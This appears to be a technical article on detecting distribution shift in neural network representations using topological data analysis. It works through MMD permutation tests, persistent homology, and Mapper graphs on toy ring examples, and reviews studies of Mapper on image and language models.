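# Detecting distribution shift in neural network representations with topological data analysis

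## Distribution shift and the shape of a feature space

Distribution shift is a difference between the probability distribution of the data used to train or validate a model and that of the data it receives later in use. A neural network returns predictions in the same form for familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so users get no warning when the data has shifted. Topological data analysis, a group of methods that describe the shape of a set of points, offers one way to look for a shift. The points here are the vectors that a trained network computes from its inputs. Researchers mostly use Mapper, which summarises the points as a graph, and persistent homology, which records the clusters, loops and cavities among them at every distance scale.

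### Kinds of shift

Suppose a hospital trains a network to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays, and a second hospital adopts it. The first hospital's data come from a distribution P (the reference population), and the second's come from a distribution Q (the target population). Both are joint distributions over an image X and a diagnosis Y, and they can differ in several ways.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of images differs between the two hospitals, P(X) ≠ Q(X), but a given image implies the same diagnosis at both, P(Y | X) = Q(Y | X). The second hospital may use a different make of scanner or have older patients. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) distinguish these two causes in *Causality matters in medical imaging* because they need different remedies. Normalising image intensities can help with a new scanner, but a model transfers to new patients only if its training data covered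 similar people.

Label shift is a change in how common the disease is: P(Y) ≠ Q(Y), with P(X | Y) = Q(X | Y), so that pneumonia looks the same wherever it occurs. The effect on predictions can still be large. Say that 10% of patients have pneumonia at the first hospital and 30% at the second, and that a certain opacity is five times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without. By Bayes' rule, a patient with that opacity has a 36% chance of pneumonia at the first hospital and a 68% chance at the second. A network that learned the first figure will understate the risk, though reweighting corrects the error if someone knows the new prevalence. (Definitions vary. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, write label shift with P(Y | X) held fixed, which the example just given contradicts.)

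In concept shift, the link between image and label changes. For example, radiologists at the second hospital may use a lower threshold for calling an opacity pneumonia. *CheXstray* (2022), a monitoring system for chest X-ray models, gives another example, in which a model that predicts deaths from COVID-19 goes out of date as treatment improves, because patients with the same lungs are now more likely to survive. Castro and colleagues see no clear solution to changes in annotation policy other than recalibrating the labels or annotating some of the data again.

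Moving a model between real hospitals mixes these kinds of shift. *A Systematic Review of Cross-Population Shifts in Medical Imaging Analysis*, a preprint covering 50 studies from 2015 to 2025, reports that performance fell by 10–25% on patient populations absent from training. That range is rough, since few of the studies used standardised external test sets.

### The representation

A network computes its output in layers. Layer l takes the vector h from the layer before it, multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned offset and applies a simple non-linear function φ to each entry:

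$$h_l(x) = \varphi\big(W_l\,h_{l-1}(x) + b_l\big), \qquad h_0(x) = x$$

Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera (2023), in *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis*, call the entries of h the activations of the layer. A representation, or feature space, is the set of vectors h for one chosen layer, together with a distance between them. The usual choice is the last hidden layer, just before the one that produces class scores.

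There are two reasons to look for shift in feature space rather than in the pixels. First, topological methods work on distances, and distances between raw images mean little. Moving an X-ray sideways by a few pixels changes nearly every pixel value but nothing of medical interest. Second, raw images have tens of thousands of dimensions, and Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) point out in *Failing Loudly* that standard multivariate tests become much less able to detect differences as the dimension grows.

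The drawback is that a layer can discard the change. If the feature vectors differ in distribution between the two hospitals, the images must differ too. But the images can differ in distribution when the feature vectors do not, because a network maps many images to the same vector. Rabanser and colleagues note that such shifts are easy to construct, but speculate that they are very rare unless an adversary designs them.

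Roschewitz and colleagues report less reassuring results. They changed the proportion of women in sets of chest X-rays and compared several encoders, the parts of networks that turn images into features. When the share of women fell from 44% to 25% in one dataset, tests on features from the pneumonia classifier itself and from a network trained to label everyday photographs missed the change, even with large samples. Tests on features from encoders trained without labels did far better. Across all the shifts in sex ratio, they detected 85% of the changes with 250 target images and all of them with 1,000. Training a classifier does little to preserve information that does not help it classify. The classifier's features may still have differed in distribution, but by too little for the test to detect. None of the detectors used topology, but a topological score computed from the same features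 would be affected by the same loss of information.

Comparing feature vectors without labels cannot detect pure concept shift, whichever layer the vectors come from. If the images at the two hospitals have the same distribution and only their diagnoses differ, the feature vectors also have the same distribution.

### Testing whether two samples differ

Two finite samples differ somewhat even when they come from the same distribution. A two-sample test checks whether they differ by more than chance would explain. It needs a statistic, a number that tends to be larger when the distributions differ, and the null distribution, which is the statistic's distribution when P = Q.

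A widely used statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, develop at length. It begins with a kernel, a function that scores how similar two points are. The Gaussian kernel is

$$k(x,y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

It equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 with distance; the bandwidth σ sets how fast. For reference vectors x₁, …, xₘ and target vectors y₁, …, yₙ the statistic is

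$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2 = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(y_i,y_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,y_j)$$

The estimate is the average similarity within the reference sample, plus the average similarity within the target sample, minus twice the average similarity between the two. It has a slight upward bias because it compares each point with itself. Leaving out those pairs and dividing by m(m−1) and n(n−1) removes the bias but allows negative values.

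A permutation test supplies the null distribution without any formula for P or Q. The analyst pools the two samples, shuffles the labels "reference" and "target", recomputes the statistic and repeats this B times. If b of the shuffles give a value at least as large as the original one, the p-value is (1 + b)/(1 + B). This works because when P = Q the labels carry no information, so the original labelling is just one more shuffle. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action* (2026) stresses that the resulting control of false alarms is exact for finite samples, not only for large ones. This control requires shuffling the right units. Roschewitz and colleagues shuffled whole mammography exams because each exam has four images, and treating those images as independent patients would have produced too many false alarms.

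The false-positive rate is the share of comparisons without a shift in which the detector reports one. An analyst sets a maximum for this rate in advance, commonly 5%, and rejects P = Q when the p-value is at or below that level. Power is the share of real shifts that the test detects at that level.

Studies of detection scores often report AUC instead, the area under the curve that plots the true alarm rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold varies. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen shifted case scores higher than a randomly chosen unshifted one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. It depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be high even when no one knows where to set the threshold. Many studies treat each input as a case, so their AUC measures how well a score identifies individual unusual inputs, not whether the population has changed.

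Suppose the reference is twelve points evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, and the target is the same set without its top three points. With σ = 1, the average similarity is 0.466 within the reference, 0.509 within the target and 0.466 between them, so the squared MMD is about 0.043. Its average over all possible shuffles of the 21 labels is higher, at 0.107, so the observed value is no evidence of a shift, even though the gap at the top of the circle is easy to see. With ten points at each position instead of one, the squared MMD is still 0.043, but the shuffled average drops to 0.010 and the test rejects at the 5% level.

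The bandwidth σ also matters. A common rule sets it to the median distance between the pooled points, but authors write the kernel differently. *Cheap Permutation Testing* (2025) divides the squared distance by twice the square of that median, while Rabanser and colleagues divide it by the median itself, so two studies that both report a median bandwidth may have used different kernels. The median is also not always a good choice. In one simulation with two-dimensional Gaussian data, *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) found a power of 0.90 at 0.3 times the median, 0.33 at the median and 0.04 at twice the median. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) found the median broadly competitive with the best fixed value. Both papers used variants of the plain two-sample test (the first tests whether two distributions differ by more than a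 set tolerance), so their results suggest that the plain test may be sensitive to bandwidth, but the figures do not carry over directly.

### What shape means

Topology studies the properties of a shape that survive stretching and bending but not tearing or gluing. Betti numbers count features of this kind. β₀ is the number of connected components, or separate pieces, β₁ is the number of independent loops, and β₂ is the number of enclosed cavities, such as the inside of a hollow ball. A loop here is a closed path around a hole that cannot be shrunk to a point within the shape. A circle has β₀ = 1 and β₁ = 1, and a filled disc has β₀ = 1 and β₁ = 0.

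Taken literally, a sample of feature vectors is a set of separate points, and its β₀ is the number of points. To give the sample a more useful shape, one can cover the points with overlapping sets and record the overlaps in a simplicial complex. Coskunuzer and Akçora (2024), in *Topological Methods in Machine Learning*, describe a simplicial complex as a collection of vertices, edges, filled triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts, in which any two pieces either do not touch or meet in a complete shared face. The complex that records the overlaps is called the nerve of the cover. It has one vertex for each set, an edge wherever two sets overlap, a triangle wherever three sets have a point in common, and so on. When the sets are convex, as discs are, the nerve has the same Betti numbers as the union of the sets.

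On the circle of twelve points, neighbours lie 0.52 apart. Discs of radius 0.3 around the points overlap only their neighbours, so the nerve is a closed chain of twelve vertices and twelve edges. For any graph, β₁ equals edges minus vertices plus components, which here is 12 − 12 + 1 = 1. The target gives an open chain of nine vertices and eight edges, so β₁ = 8 − 9 + 1 = 0 and the loop is gone. At a radius of 0.25 no discs touch, and the circle splits into twelve separate pieces and the target into nine. At 0.87 the discs at the two ends of the open chain meet across the gap, and the target has a loop again. A Betti number therefore depends on both the sample and the scale, and the difficulty of choosing a scale motivates persistent homology.

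Shape can distinguish distributions that have the same mean and covariance. Points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 have mean zero and variance ½ in each coordinate, with no correlation between coordinates. A Gaussian cloud can have the same mean and covariance, but it has no hole. Topology isn't necessary for detection, though. Gretton and colleagues show that with a Gaussian kernel, the population MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so with enough data it can detect the missing hole or any other difference.

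Gretton and colleagues also prove that no test can have good power at a fixed sample size against every possible difference. They draw m² points from P and let Q be the distribution that picks among those points at random. A sample of m points from Q then has more than a 60% chance of containing no repeats, in which case it is a sample from P. Every statistic is therefore better at detecting some kinds of difference than others, and a topological one is better at detecting differences in holes, gaps and separate pieces.

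However, Betti numbers miss other kinds of shift. Sliding the whole circle five units to the right moves the mean a long way but changes no Betti number, and a new scanner that adds the same offset to every feature vector would have just this effect. Rotation also leaves the Betti numbers unchanged, as does enlargement if the scale grows in proportion. Label shift is harder to handle because it changes how many patients fall in each region of feature space without moving the regions. The shape stays the same unless a class disappears or becomes too rare to sample. Topological methods can recover some of this information by tracking position and patient counts, for instance by placing both populations on one graph, but detection then depends on the counts rather than the shape.

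### Three questions about a shift

Rabanser and colleagues set out to detect a shift, characterise it and judge whether it is harmful. Any claim for a topological method is easier to understand if we separate the same three questions: whether the population has changed, where in feature space it has changed, and whether the change matters for the model.

A permutation test can answer the first question with a known false-positive rate, but a single MMD value provides almost no information about the second. Graphs of feature space are appealing mainly because they address the second question, since an analyst can look up which patients lie in the part that changed. However, as the 21 points showed, seeing a gap in a graph cannot replace a statistical test.

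Answering the third question requires labels or an assumption in their place. As a shortcut, Rabanser and colleagues suggest training a classifier to tell the two populations apart, having an expert label the inputs it most confidently assigns to the target, and checking the original model's accuracy on those. The result can warn of a problem but doesn't estimate accuracy at the new hospital, because the method deliberately selects the most unusual patients. The broken circle would produce few such patients, since its target population lacks a group that the reference had and contains nobody new. If images still imply the same diagnoses, the model will do as well on each remaining kind of patient as it did before.

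## How Mapper turns feature vectors into a graph

Mapper summarises a set of points as a graph whose nodes are groups of nearby points. *Topological Methods for the Analysis of High Dimensional Data Sets* (Singh, Mémoli and Carlsson, 2007) describes the idea behind it as "partial clustering". The method cuts the data into overlapping slices, clusters each slice separately, and links two clusters when they share points. When the points are feature vectors, an analyst can inspect any node to see which inputs it holds.

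### The steps

The analyst first chooses a distance d between points. Euclidean distance is common for feature vectors, and some authors use cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two vectors. The analyst then chooses a filter f, which gives each point a number. This can be a coordinate, the length of the vector, an estimate of how crowded the point's surroundings are, or any other quantity the analyst wants to use to organise the data. In the studies that Madukpe, Ugoala and Zulkepli (2025) list in *A Comprehensive Review of the Mapper Algorithm, a Topological Data Analysis Technique*, the most common filter is principal component analysis, which measures each point along the directions in which the data vary most. An unsuitable filter can produce a misleading graph, as *A Three Axis Evaluation Framework for Mapper Algorithms* (2026) warns.

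The third choice is the cover, a set of overlapping intervals that together contain all the filter values. Suppose the values span a range of length L, and the analyst wants S equal intervals with gain g, meaning that each interval shares a fraction g of its length with the next. Each interval then has length

$$r = \frac{L}{S-(S-1)\,g}$$

and starts a distance (1 − g)r after the one before it. Every interval picks out a slice of the data, namely the points whose filter values fall inside it.

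The last choice is a clustering method, which can be any method. Singh and colleagues used single linkage, which starts with each point in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. Stopping when the closest groups are more than δ apart gives the same result as joining every pair of points at most δ apart and taking the connected groups. Carrière, Michel and Oudot (2017) analyse this version in *Statistical analysis and parameter selection for Mapper*, and the following pseudocode describes it.

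```
Mapper(points X, distance d, filter f, intervals I_1 ... I_S, linkage distance δ)

    nodes = empty list
    for s = 1 to S:
        slice = all points x in X with f(x) in I_s
        join every pair x, y in slice with d(x, y) ≤ δ
        for each connected group C in slice:
            add C to nodes

    edges = empty list
    for each pair of nodes A, B:
        if A and B have at least one point in common:
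            add (A, B) to edges

    return nodes, edges
```

Clustering uses the distances between the original vectors, not between their filter values. Two vectors with the same filter value therefore end up in different nodes if no chain of close neighbours within the slice connects them.

The result is like the nerve built from discs around the twelve points of the circle, except that the sets are clusters and the graph records only which pairs overlap. Recording only pairs can add false loops. If three clusters share a point, the nerve contains a filled triangle, but the graph contains only its three edges, which count as a loop in β₁. Carrière and colleagues avoid this by keeping the gain below one half, so that no filter value lies in more than two intervals. One example from Singh and colleagues uses a larger overlap of two thirds, with four intervals covering the range from 0 to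 2, and the value 1 lies in all four.

### The ring example

The twelve reference points lie every 30° on a circle of radius 1, measured anticlockwise from the rightmost point. The filter is the horizontal coordinate x, and four intervals with a gain of 0.4 cover its range from −1 to 1. By the formula, each interval has length 2/(4 − 1.2) = 0.714, and a new one starts every 0.429. Neighbouring points are 0.52 apart, so single linkage at δ = 0.6 joins each point only to its neighbours on the circle.

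| Node | Interval of x | Points in the node | Size | Mean x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 to −0.286 | 120°, 150°, 180°, 210°, 240° | 5 | −0.75 |
| B | −0.571 to 0.143 | 90°, 120° | 2 | −0.25 |
| C | −0.571 to 0.143 | 240°, 270° | 2 | −0.25 |
| D | −0.143 to 0.571 | 60°, 90° | 2 | 0.25 |
| E | −0.143 to 0.571 | 270°, 300° | 2 | 0.25 |
| F | 0.286 to 1 | 300°, 330°, 0°, 30°, 60° | 5 | 0.75 |

From left to right, the slices contain 1, 2, 2 and 1 clusters. Nodes A and B share the point at 120°, B and D share 90°, and D and F share 60°. Along the bottom, F and E share 300°, E and C share 270°, and C and A share 240°. Each shared point gives an edge, and the six edges join the six nodes into one closed loop, A–B–D–F–E–C–A, so β₁ = 6 − 6 + 1 = 1, the same as for a circle. The node sizes add up to 18 rather than 12 because six of the points lie in two intervals.

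Clustering all twelve points at once with the same δ would give a single cluster and no sign of the hole. Slicing reveals the hole because the two middle slices leave out the left and right ends of the circle. Within each of these slices, nothing connects the top pair of points to the bottom pair, and the two pairs are at least 1.73 apart. The overlaps between slices then show how the clusters connect. Any δ from 0.52 up to 1.73 gives the same graph here. Singh and colleagues look for a gap among the distances at which groups merge instead of fixing δ in advance. In the second slice those distances are 0.52, 0.52 and 1.73, so their rule would also separate the top pair from the bottom one.

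Nodes B and D contain only points from the top of the circle. The target population has none of these points, so its graph cannot close into a loop in this way.

### The Reeb graph

With a filter that returns one number, Mapper approximates an older construction called the Reeb graph, which applies to a continuous shape rather than a sample of points. Take a shape with a continuous function f on it. The level set at c is the set of all points where f equals c. It may consist of several separate pieces, and the Reeb graph shrinks each piece to a single point. Formally, it merges x and x′ whenever

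$$f(x)=f(x')=c \quad\text{and}\quad x,\,x' \text{ lie in the same connected component of } f^{-1}(c).$$

For a circle with the horizontal coordinate as f, the level sets at −1 and 1 are single points, and every level set between them is a pair of points, one on the upper arc and one on the lower. The Reeb graph is therefore also a loop, with a node at each end and two arcs joining them. For a filled disc, every level set is in one piece, so the Reeb graph is a line.

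A hollow sphere also gives a line, because each of its level sets is a single circle or point. The Reeb graph therefore cannot distinguish a hollow sphere from a solid ball, and neither can a Mapper graph that approximates it. Singh and colleagues note that finding cavities requires several filters at once and a complex with filled triangles as well as edges.

Mapper replaces each level with an interval and each connected component with a cluster. On a continuous shape, a sufficiently fine cover recovers the Reeb graph. On a sample, very narrow intervals contain too few points to cluster, so the cover has to suit the amount of data. Carrière and colleagues prove that, with suitable settings, the Mapper graph is an optimal estimator of the Reeb graph. Their proof assumes that the points come from a smooth, bounded manifold (a curved surface of any dimension) and that the filter is well behaved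 on it. Feature vectors from a real network may not meet these conditions. Carrière and colleagues also warn that Mapper is not robust to outliers, and they show that changing the settings can make loops and branches appear or disappear on the same dataset.

### What the graph keeps and what it discards

The graph preserves the data's separate pieces, branches, and loops. Each node also records which data points it contains. *HOLE* (2025), which presents another topological tool for interpreting networks, points out that numerical summaries of persistent homology discard the information about which data points form each topological feature.

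Like the Betti numbers, the nodes and edges do not record position or overall size. Sliding the circle five units to the right gives the same six nodes and six edges if the intervals move with it. Edge lengths in a drawing have no meaning, since layout software usually chooses them to keep the picture legible. The number of edges on a path between two nodes is not a reliable measure of distance, because it depends on how many intervals the analyst chose.

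Some of this information is easy to store alongside the graph. Singh and colleagues size each node by its number of points and colour it by its filter value. In the ring example, the mean x of node A would change from −0.75 to 4.25 after the slide, so the colours would show a shift that doesn't appear in the nodes and edges.

Node sizes can reveal label shift. Suppose each of the twelve positions has ten patients, and the five positions in node F then gain ten more each. The graph keeps the same nodes and edges, but node F grows from 50 patients to 100.

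An edge also doesn't show how many points two nodes share. One shared point is enough to create an edge, and each edge in the ring graph comes from exactly one. In a large dataset, a single odd input between two groups can produce the same edge as a thousand ordinary ones. Storing the number of shared points with each edge would distinguish these cases.

### Mapper graphs of image and language models

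Researchers have mostly used Mapper to see how a trained network organises a single population. The best-known examples date from before 2025.

In *Experimental Observations of the Topology of Convolutional Neural Network Activations*, Purvine, Brown and colleagues (2023) studied ResNet-18, an image classifier, on the 50,000 training photographs of the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10. A convolutional layer produces a separate vector for each position in an image, so a point in their graphs represents part of a photograph. They used either one random position per image or every position. Their filter was the L2 norm, which is the length of a vector. On the ring, this filter would produce a single node, since every point is at distance 1 from the centre. The article leaves the other settings, including those for clustering, to a technical appendix.

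At layer 16, the last convolutional layer the authors graphed, nodes with short vectors and mixed classes formed a central region, and branches led from it to nodes with longer vectors and a single class. The branches became less distinct in earlier layers, but they were visible at layer 15 when the authors used the position in each image that covered the most foreground. The last layers of four networks, including AlexNet and two versions of Inception, gave similar graphs on ten classes from ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs.

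One of their experiments is close to a test for distribution shift. They added random noise to every pixel of all 50,000 images and rebuilt the graph at layer 16. The graph looked stable at a noise level of 0.1, and the classes became harder to tell apart as the level rose to 0.6. This suggests that a Mapper graph can respond to a change in the inputs, but they compared the graphs by eye. They did not estimate how often the graphs of two clean samples would look this different, so the experiment gives no false-positive rate or power.

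Networks usually separate classes more cleanly on their training images than on new ones. If the reference graph is built from training images, a graph of new images from the same distribution could therefore have more nodes that mix classes, and an analyst might mistake this difference for a shift. Building the reference graph from held-out data would avoid this problem.

Rathore, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *TopoBERT*, applied Mapper to language models. Their main example is BERT-base, fine-tuned to classify the meanings of prepositions. Each point is the 768-dimensional vector of one preposition in its sentence. They examined layers 1, 4, 9 and 12 using Euclidean distance, the L2 norm as the filter, and 50 intervals with an overlap of one half. They clustered the points with DBSCAN, which grows clusters from points that have enough close neighbours and discards isolated points as noise.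 Their default setting requires at least three points in a neighbourhood. On the small ring, with a radius of 0.6, that rule would delete all four two-point nodes and leave A and F unconnected.

Before fine-tuning, the graphs at layers 9 and 12 consisted of one large chain of nodes with mixed labels, plus scattered single nodes. Fine-tuning split these graphs into separate chains, most with a single label, but barely changed the graph at layer 1. In RoBERTa-base, a related model, one chain ran from sentences that open with a clause beginning with "as" to sentences in which "as" comes later, although all of them had the same label.

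Both groups measured how well nodes separate the classes, and both called the measure purity, but they defined it differently. Purvine and colleagues divide 1 by the number of classes in the node. A node with 99 cats and one dog therefore scores 0.5, the same as a node with 50 of each. Rathore and colleagues use entropy, which takes the proportions into account:

$$\text{purity} = 1-\frac{H(\text{labels in the node})}{H(\text{labels spread evenly over all classes})}$$

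With ten classes, the two nodes now score 0.98 and 0.70. The entropy version suits large nodes better, where a single mislabelled input would otherwise halve the score.

Rathore and colleagues found that average purity on the training examples followed accuracy on the validation examples during fine-tuning, with a correlation of 0.930 at layer 9. This correlation is limited evidence because both quantities rise early in training and then level off, and any two curves of that shape correlate strongly. In a more informative experiment, they attached each validation example to the node of its nearest training example and used that node's purity to predict whether the model would classify the example correctly. The model classified about 80% of the examples correctly, so always predicting success would be right about 80% of the time. When the purity rule predicted success, it was right more often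 than that, though it missed some of the examples that the model got right. The rule needs labels only for the training data, which would be useful at a new hospital. However, the training and validation examples came from the same dataset, so the experiment did not test whether purity still predicts errors after a shift.

### When the points are not inputs

In some Mapper studies of networks, the points are parts of the network instead of inputs. *Interpreting Deep Learning Features for Myoelectric Control* (Côté-Allard, Campbell et al., 2020) compares 79 hand-designed features with the features learned by a network that recognises hand gestures from muscle signals. The signals came from an armband worn by 22 people, and the network had six convolutional blocks with 64 features each. Each feature was a point, and its coordinates were its values across all the recordings.

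The authors first reduced the coordinates with principal component analysis, then used t-SNE, which places similar points close together on a plane, as the filter. This filter gives each point two values and so needs a two-dimensional cover, so the slices were 25 squares with an overlap of 65%. Within each square, they clustered the points with Ward's method, which merges the groups whose merger adds least to the variance within clusters and normally uses Euclidean distance.

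In the graph of learned and handcrafted features, the two kinds lay along crossing axes. Most of the nodes that contained both kinds held features from the last block. Handcrafted features that measure frequency shared no node with any learned feature, but the network still encoded frequency. When the authors trained an extra output at each block to predict the handcrafted features, the middle blocks predicted the frequency features best. This information was spread across several learned features, so a graph that treats each feature as a separate point could not show it.

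Overlap inflates the number of loops. The same study describes the graph of learned features as a long branch with one loop, but the graph has 115 nodes and 672 edges, so the formula for β₁ gives at least 672 − 115 + 1 = 558 loops. Nearly all of these probably come from features that lie in several squares at once, so a program that counted loops in this graph would mostly be measuring the cover.

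*Topological Data Analysis and Mechanistic Interpretability*, a blog post that uses a company's own variant of Mapper for part of its analysis, includes graphs of the weights of VGG16, another image classifier. The graphs show that the weight vectors in the first two layers form a circle of edge detectors. Such graphs describe the model well but cannot reveal distribution shift, because a trained network's weights stay the same whatever inputs it receives.

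### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies compare several graphs instead of examining one. In *Latent Space Topology Evolution in Multilayer Perceptrons*, Paluzo-Hidalgo (2025) builds a cover of the feature vectors at every layer of a simple network and constructs the nerve of each cover. Maps between the nerves are used to follow groups of inputs from one layer to the next. The aim is to find layers that change little and could be removed. The experiments use synthetic and medical data.

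Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026), in *TopoAlign*, compare Mapper graphs of the same inputs across models, layers or stages of training. They say earlier work mostly analysed one model in isolation or compared graphs by hand. One of their examples compares graphs of words from the final layer of BERT-base after the second and sixth epochs of fine-tuning (an epoch is one pass through the training data). They use the L2 norm as the default filter, cluster with DBSCAN, and keep the settings identical for both graphs. They then link a node in one graph to a node in the other if the two share any inputs. A cluster has split if its node links to several nodes in the other graph, and clusters have merged if their nodes all link to the same one.

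These links exist only because both graphs contain the same inputs. Two hospitals have different patients, so the nodes in a graph of the reference population would share no members with the nodes in a graph of the target population. Comparing the populations requires either another way to match nodes or a single graph that contains both populations.

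## One graph for both populations: locating and explaining a difference

A single graph of both populations shows where they differ, whereas a distance between two separate graphs usually reduces the whole difference to one number. Each node of the single graph holds a mix of reference and target points, and the analyst can look up the patients in any node with an unusual mix.

### The pooled graph

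The analyst pools the m reference vectors and n target vectors, sets the population labels aside and runs Mapper on all of them. Once the graph is finished, the labels come back, and each node v gets a target share:

$$\text{share}(v)=\frac{\text{number of target points in } v}{\text{number of points in } v}$$

If the populations have the same distribution, the shares should scatter around n/(m + n). In the ring example this is 9/21, or 43%. With the same filter and cover as before, the pooled points give these nodes:

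| Node | Place on the ring | Reference points | Target points | Target share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | left | 5 | 4 | 44% |
| B | upper middle | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| C | lower middle | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| D | upper middle | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| E | lower middle | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| F | right | 5 | 4 | 44% |

The pooled graph keeps the loop because reference points fill the gap left by the missing target points. It has the same six nodes and six edges as the reference graph, so its shape doesn't reveal the shift. The shift is visible in the share of each node's points that come from each population, since nodes B and D contain only reference points.

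Nodes C and E are above 43% even though the target has gained no points there, because shares are relative. Each remaining position holds one ninth of the target population but one twelfth of the reference population, so losing one group raises the target's share everywhere else. A slight excess of target points across many nodes may therefore come from a loss elsewhere on the graph.

Pooling also lets the target points influence the graph. Suppose the target contains one extra point with a horizontal coordinate of 9. The filter values then run from −1 to 9, and four intervals with a gain of 0.4 are each 3.57 long. The first interval contains the whole ring, so single linkage joins it into one node, and the difference between top and bottom disappears. Target points can also connect two groups that were separate in the reference, so that one node holds both.

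### A graph built from the reference alone

The other design builds the graph from reference points and then places the target points on it. The analyst computes each target point's filter value with the same function, finds the intervals that contain it, and looks in each of those slices for reference points within the linkage distance δ. The target point joins the node that holds the nearest such reference point. The graph doesn't change, so this design suits monitoring. A hospital can place each month's patients on the same nodes and follow the counts over time.

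Some target points will not belong to any node. A point whose filter value lies outside the reference range falls in no interval, and software that only counts the points in each node will omit it without warning. If the whole target ring moved five units to the right, every target point would be omitted, and a very obvious shift would appear as a graph with no target points. A point can also have a filter value within the reference range but be too far from every reference point to join a node. For example, a target point at the centre of the ring has a horizontal coordinate of 0, which lies in the second and third intervals, but it is 1 away from every reference point, which is more than the δ of 0.6.

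Two common workarounds hide such points. One extends the first and last intervals to infinity, and the other assigns every point to the node of its nearest reference point, however distant, as Rathore and colleagues did with their validation examples. Keeping an "unplaced" category and counting the points in it is safer. The count should be compared with a baseline, because a few new patients from the reference population would also fall outside the range. With m reference points and a continuous filter, a new point from the same distribution falls below the lowest reference value or above the highest with probability 2/(m + 1), which is about two in every thousand new patients when m is 1,000.

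A new group of patients can form its own nodes on the pooled graph, with a target share near 100%, and the analyst can see whether it is one group or several. On the reference graph, these patients are only unplaced points, and the analyst needs a second graph to describe them.

### Testing one node and testing the whole graph

Suppose the two samples are the same size, the pooled graph has 60 nodes, and one node of 40 points contains 34 from the target. If population had nothing to do with position, each point in the node would be equally likely to come from either sample. The chance of 34 or more target points would be

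$$\Pr(K\ge 34)=\sum_{k=34}^{40}\binom{40}{k}\frac{1}{2^{40}}\approx 4.2\times 10^{-6},$$

or about 4.2 in a million. The analyst would have noticed an extreme mix in any of the 60 nodes, so the Bonferroni correction multiplies the figure by 60, which gives 0.00025. This test is one-sided and looks only for too many target points. Doubling the result to 0.0005 allows for nodes with too few as well. (The binomial formula is an approximation, since the total number of target points is fixed. It is close when the node holds a small part of the data.)

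The nodes are not independent, because Mapper makes them overlap by design. On the 21-point ring, a random shuffle of the population labels leaves node B without target points 31% of the time, and node D equally often. If the nodes were independent, both would lack target points in about 10% of shuffles, but the true figure is 17% because they share the point at 90°. Chance differences therefore tend to appear in neighbouring nodes together, and three neighbouring nodes with a high target share may reflect a single coincidence. The Bonferroni correction remains valid under any dependence, but it is stricter than necessary when nodes share many points. Methods that assume independence are not valid, such as multiplying node p-values together or comparing the number of significant nodes with the number expected from independent nodes.

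A permutation test handles the overlap directly. The analyst keeps the pooled graph fixed, shuffles the labels "reference" and "target" over the points, and recomputes every share. A suitable statistic for the whole graph is the largest standardised deviation in any node:

$$T=\max_v \frac{|k_v-n_v\pi|}{\sqrt{n_v\,\pi(1-\pi)\,\frac{N-n_v}{N-1}}}$$

Here k_v is the number of target points in node v, n_v is the number of points in it, N is the total number of points and π is the overall target share. As with the MMD, the p-value comes from comparing the real T with the values of T from the shuffles. Every shuffle keeps the same overlaps, so the null distribution accounts for them. A p-value as low as 0.00025 requires at least 3,999 shuffles.

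The graph can stay fixed across shuffles because it doesn't depend on the labels, so every shuffle would produce the same one. Some ordinary choices do make the graph depend on the labels: fitting the principal components on reference data only, using a filter trained to tell the populations apart, or trying several covers and keeping the one with the clearest contrast. An analyst who makes any of these choices must repeat it inside every shuffle. As before, the reference points should come from held-out images, and the shuffle should keep each patient's images together.

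A graph built from the reference alone also breaks the condition, because reference points always have a place on it and target points may not. To fix this, the analyst can split the reference sample, build the graph from one part, and place the other part on it in the same way as the target. The analyst then shuffles labels only between the held-out reference points and the target points. Splitting leaves less reference data for each step, but the held-out points also provide a baseline for how many points go unplaced.

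On the 21-point ring, 22% of all shuffles leave two or more nodes without target points, so the two reference-only nodes are not evidence of a shift. The MMD test also gave no evidence of a shift on these points. With ten patients at each position, node B holds 20 reference patients and no target patients. The chance of a shuffle producing this falls to about 7 in a million, or 0.00004 after correction for six nodes.

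### Joining nodes into regions

A real difference will often cover several neighbouring nodes. *Hotspot identification for Mapper graphs* (Loughrey, Orr and colleagues, 2020) gives an algorithm for finding such regions. The algorithm takes any attribute of the data points, such as survival, and gives each node the average over its points. A hotspot is a connected set of nodes with similar averages that differ clearly from those of the surrounding nodes. It must also be large enough not to be an outlier, but smaller than its surroundings. If the attribute is 1 for target points and 0 for reference points, the node average is the target share, so the algorithm can also be used to look for regions of shift, though Loughrey and colleagues did not use it for this.

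The algorithm gives each edge a length equal to the difference between the averages at its two ends. Single linkage then joins nodes along edges no longer than a threshold τ. In the pooled ring, the edge between B and D has length 0, the edges that join them to A and F have length 0.44, and the rest are at most 0.06. With τ = 0.1, the ring splits into two regions, B–D with an average share of 0 and A–C–E–F with an average share of 0.47. B–D is a hotspot if the minimum difference is 0.15 and the minimum size is two nodes.

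The algorithm includes no significance test, so it gives the same answer whether the ring has 21 points or 210. An analyst can use it to describe a difference that a permutation test has already found, or can use its largest regional contrast as the permutation statistic, provided the algorithm is rerun for every shuffle.

It can also miss gradual change. The definition limits the difference between any two nodes of a hotspot, but single linkage limits only the difference across each edge. If the target share rises from 10% to 90% along a chain of nodes in steps of 8 points, the difference across every edge is below τ = 0.1, so single linkage merges the whole chain into one region. A target population that is somewhat older than the reference could produce this pattern.

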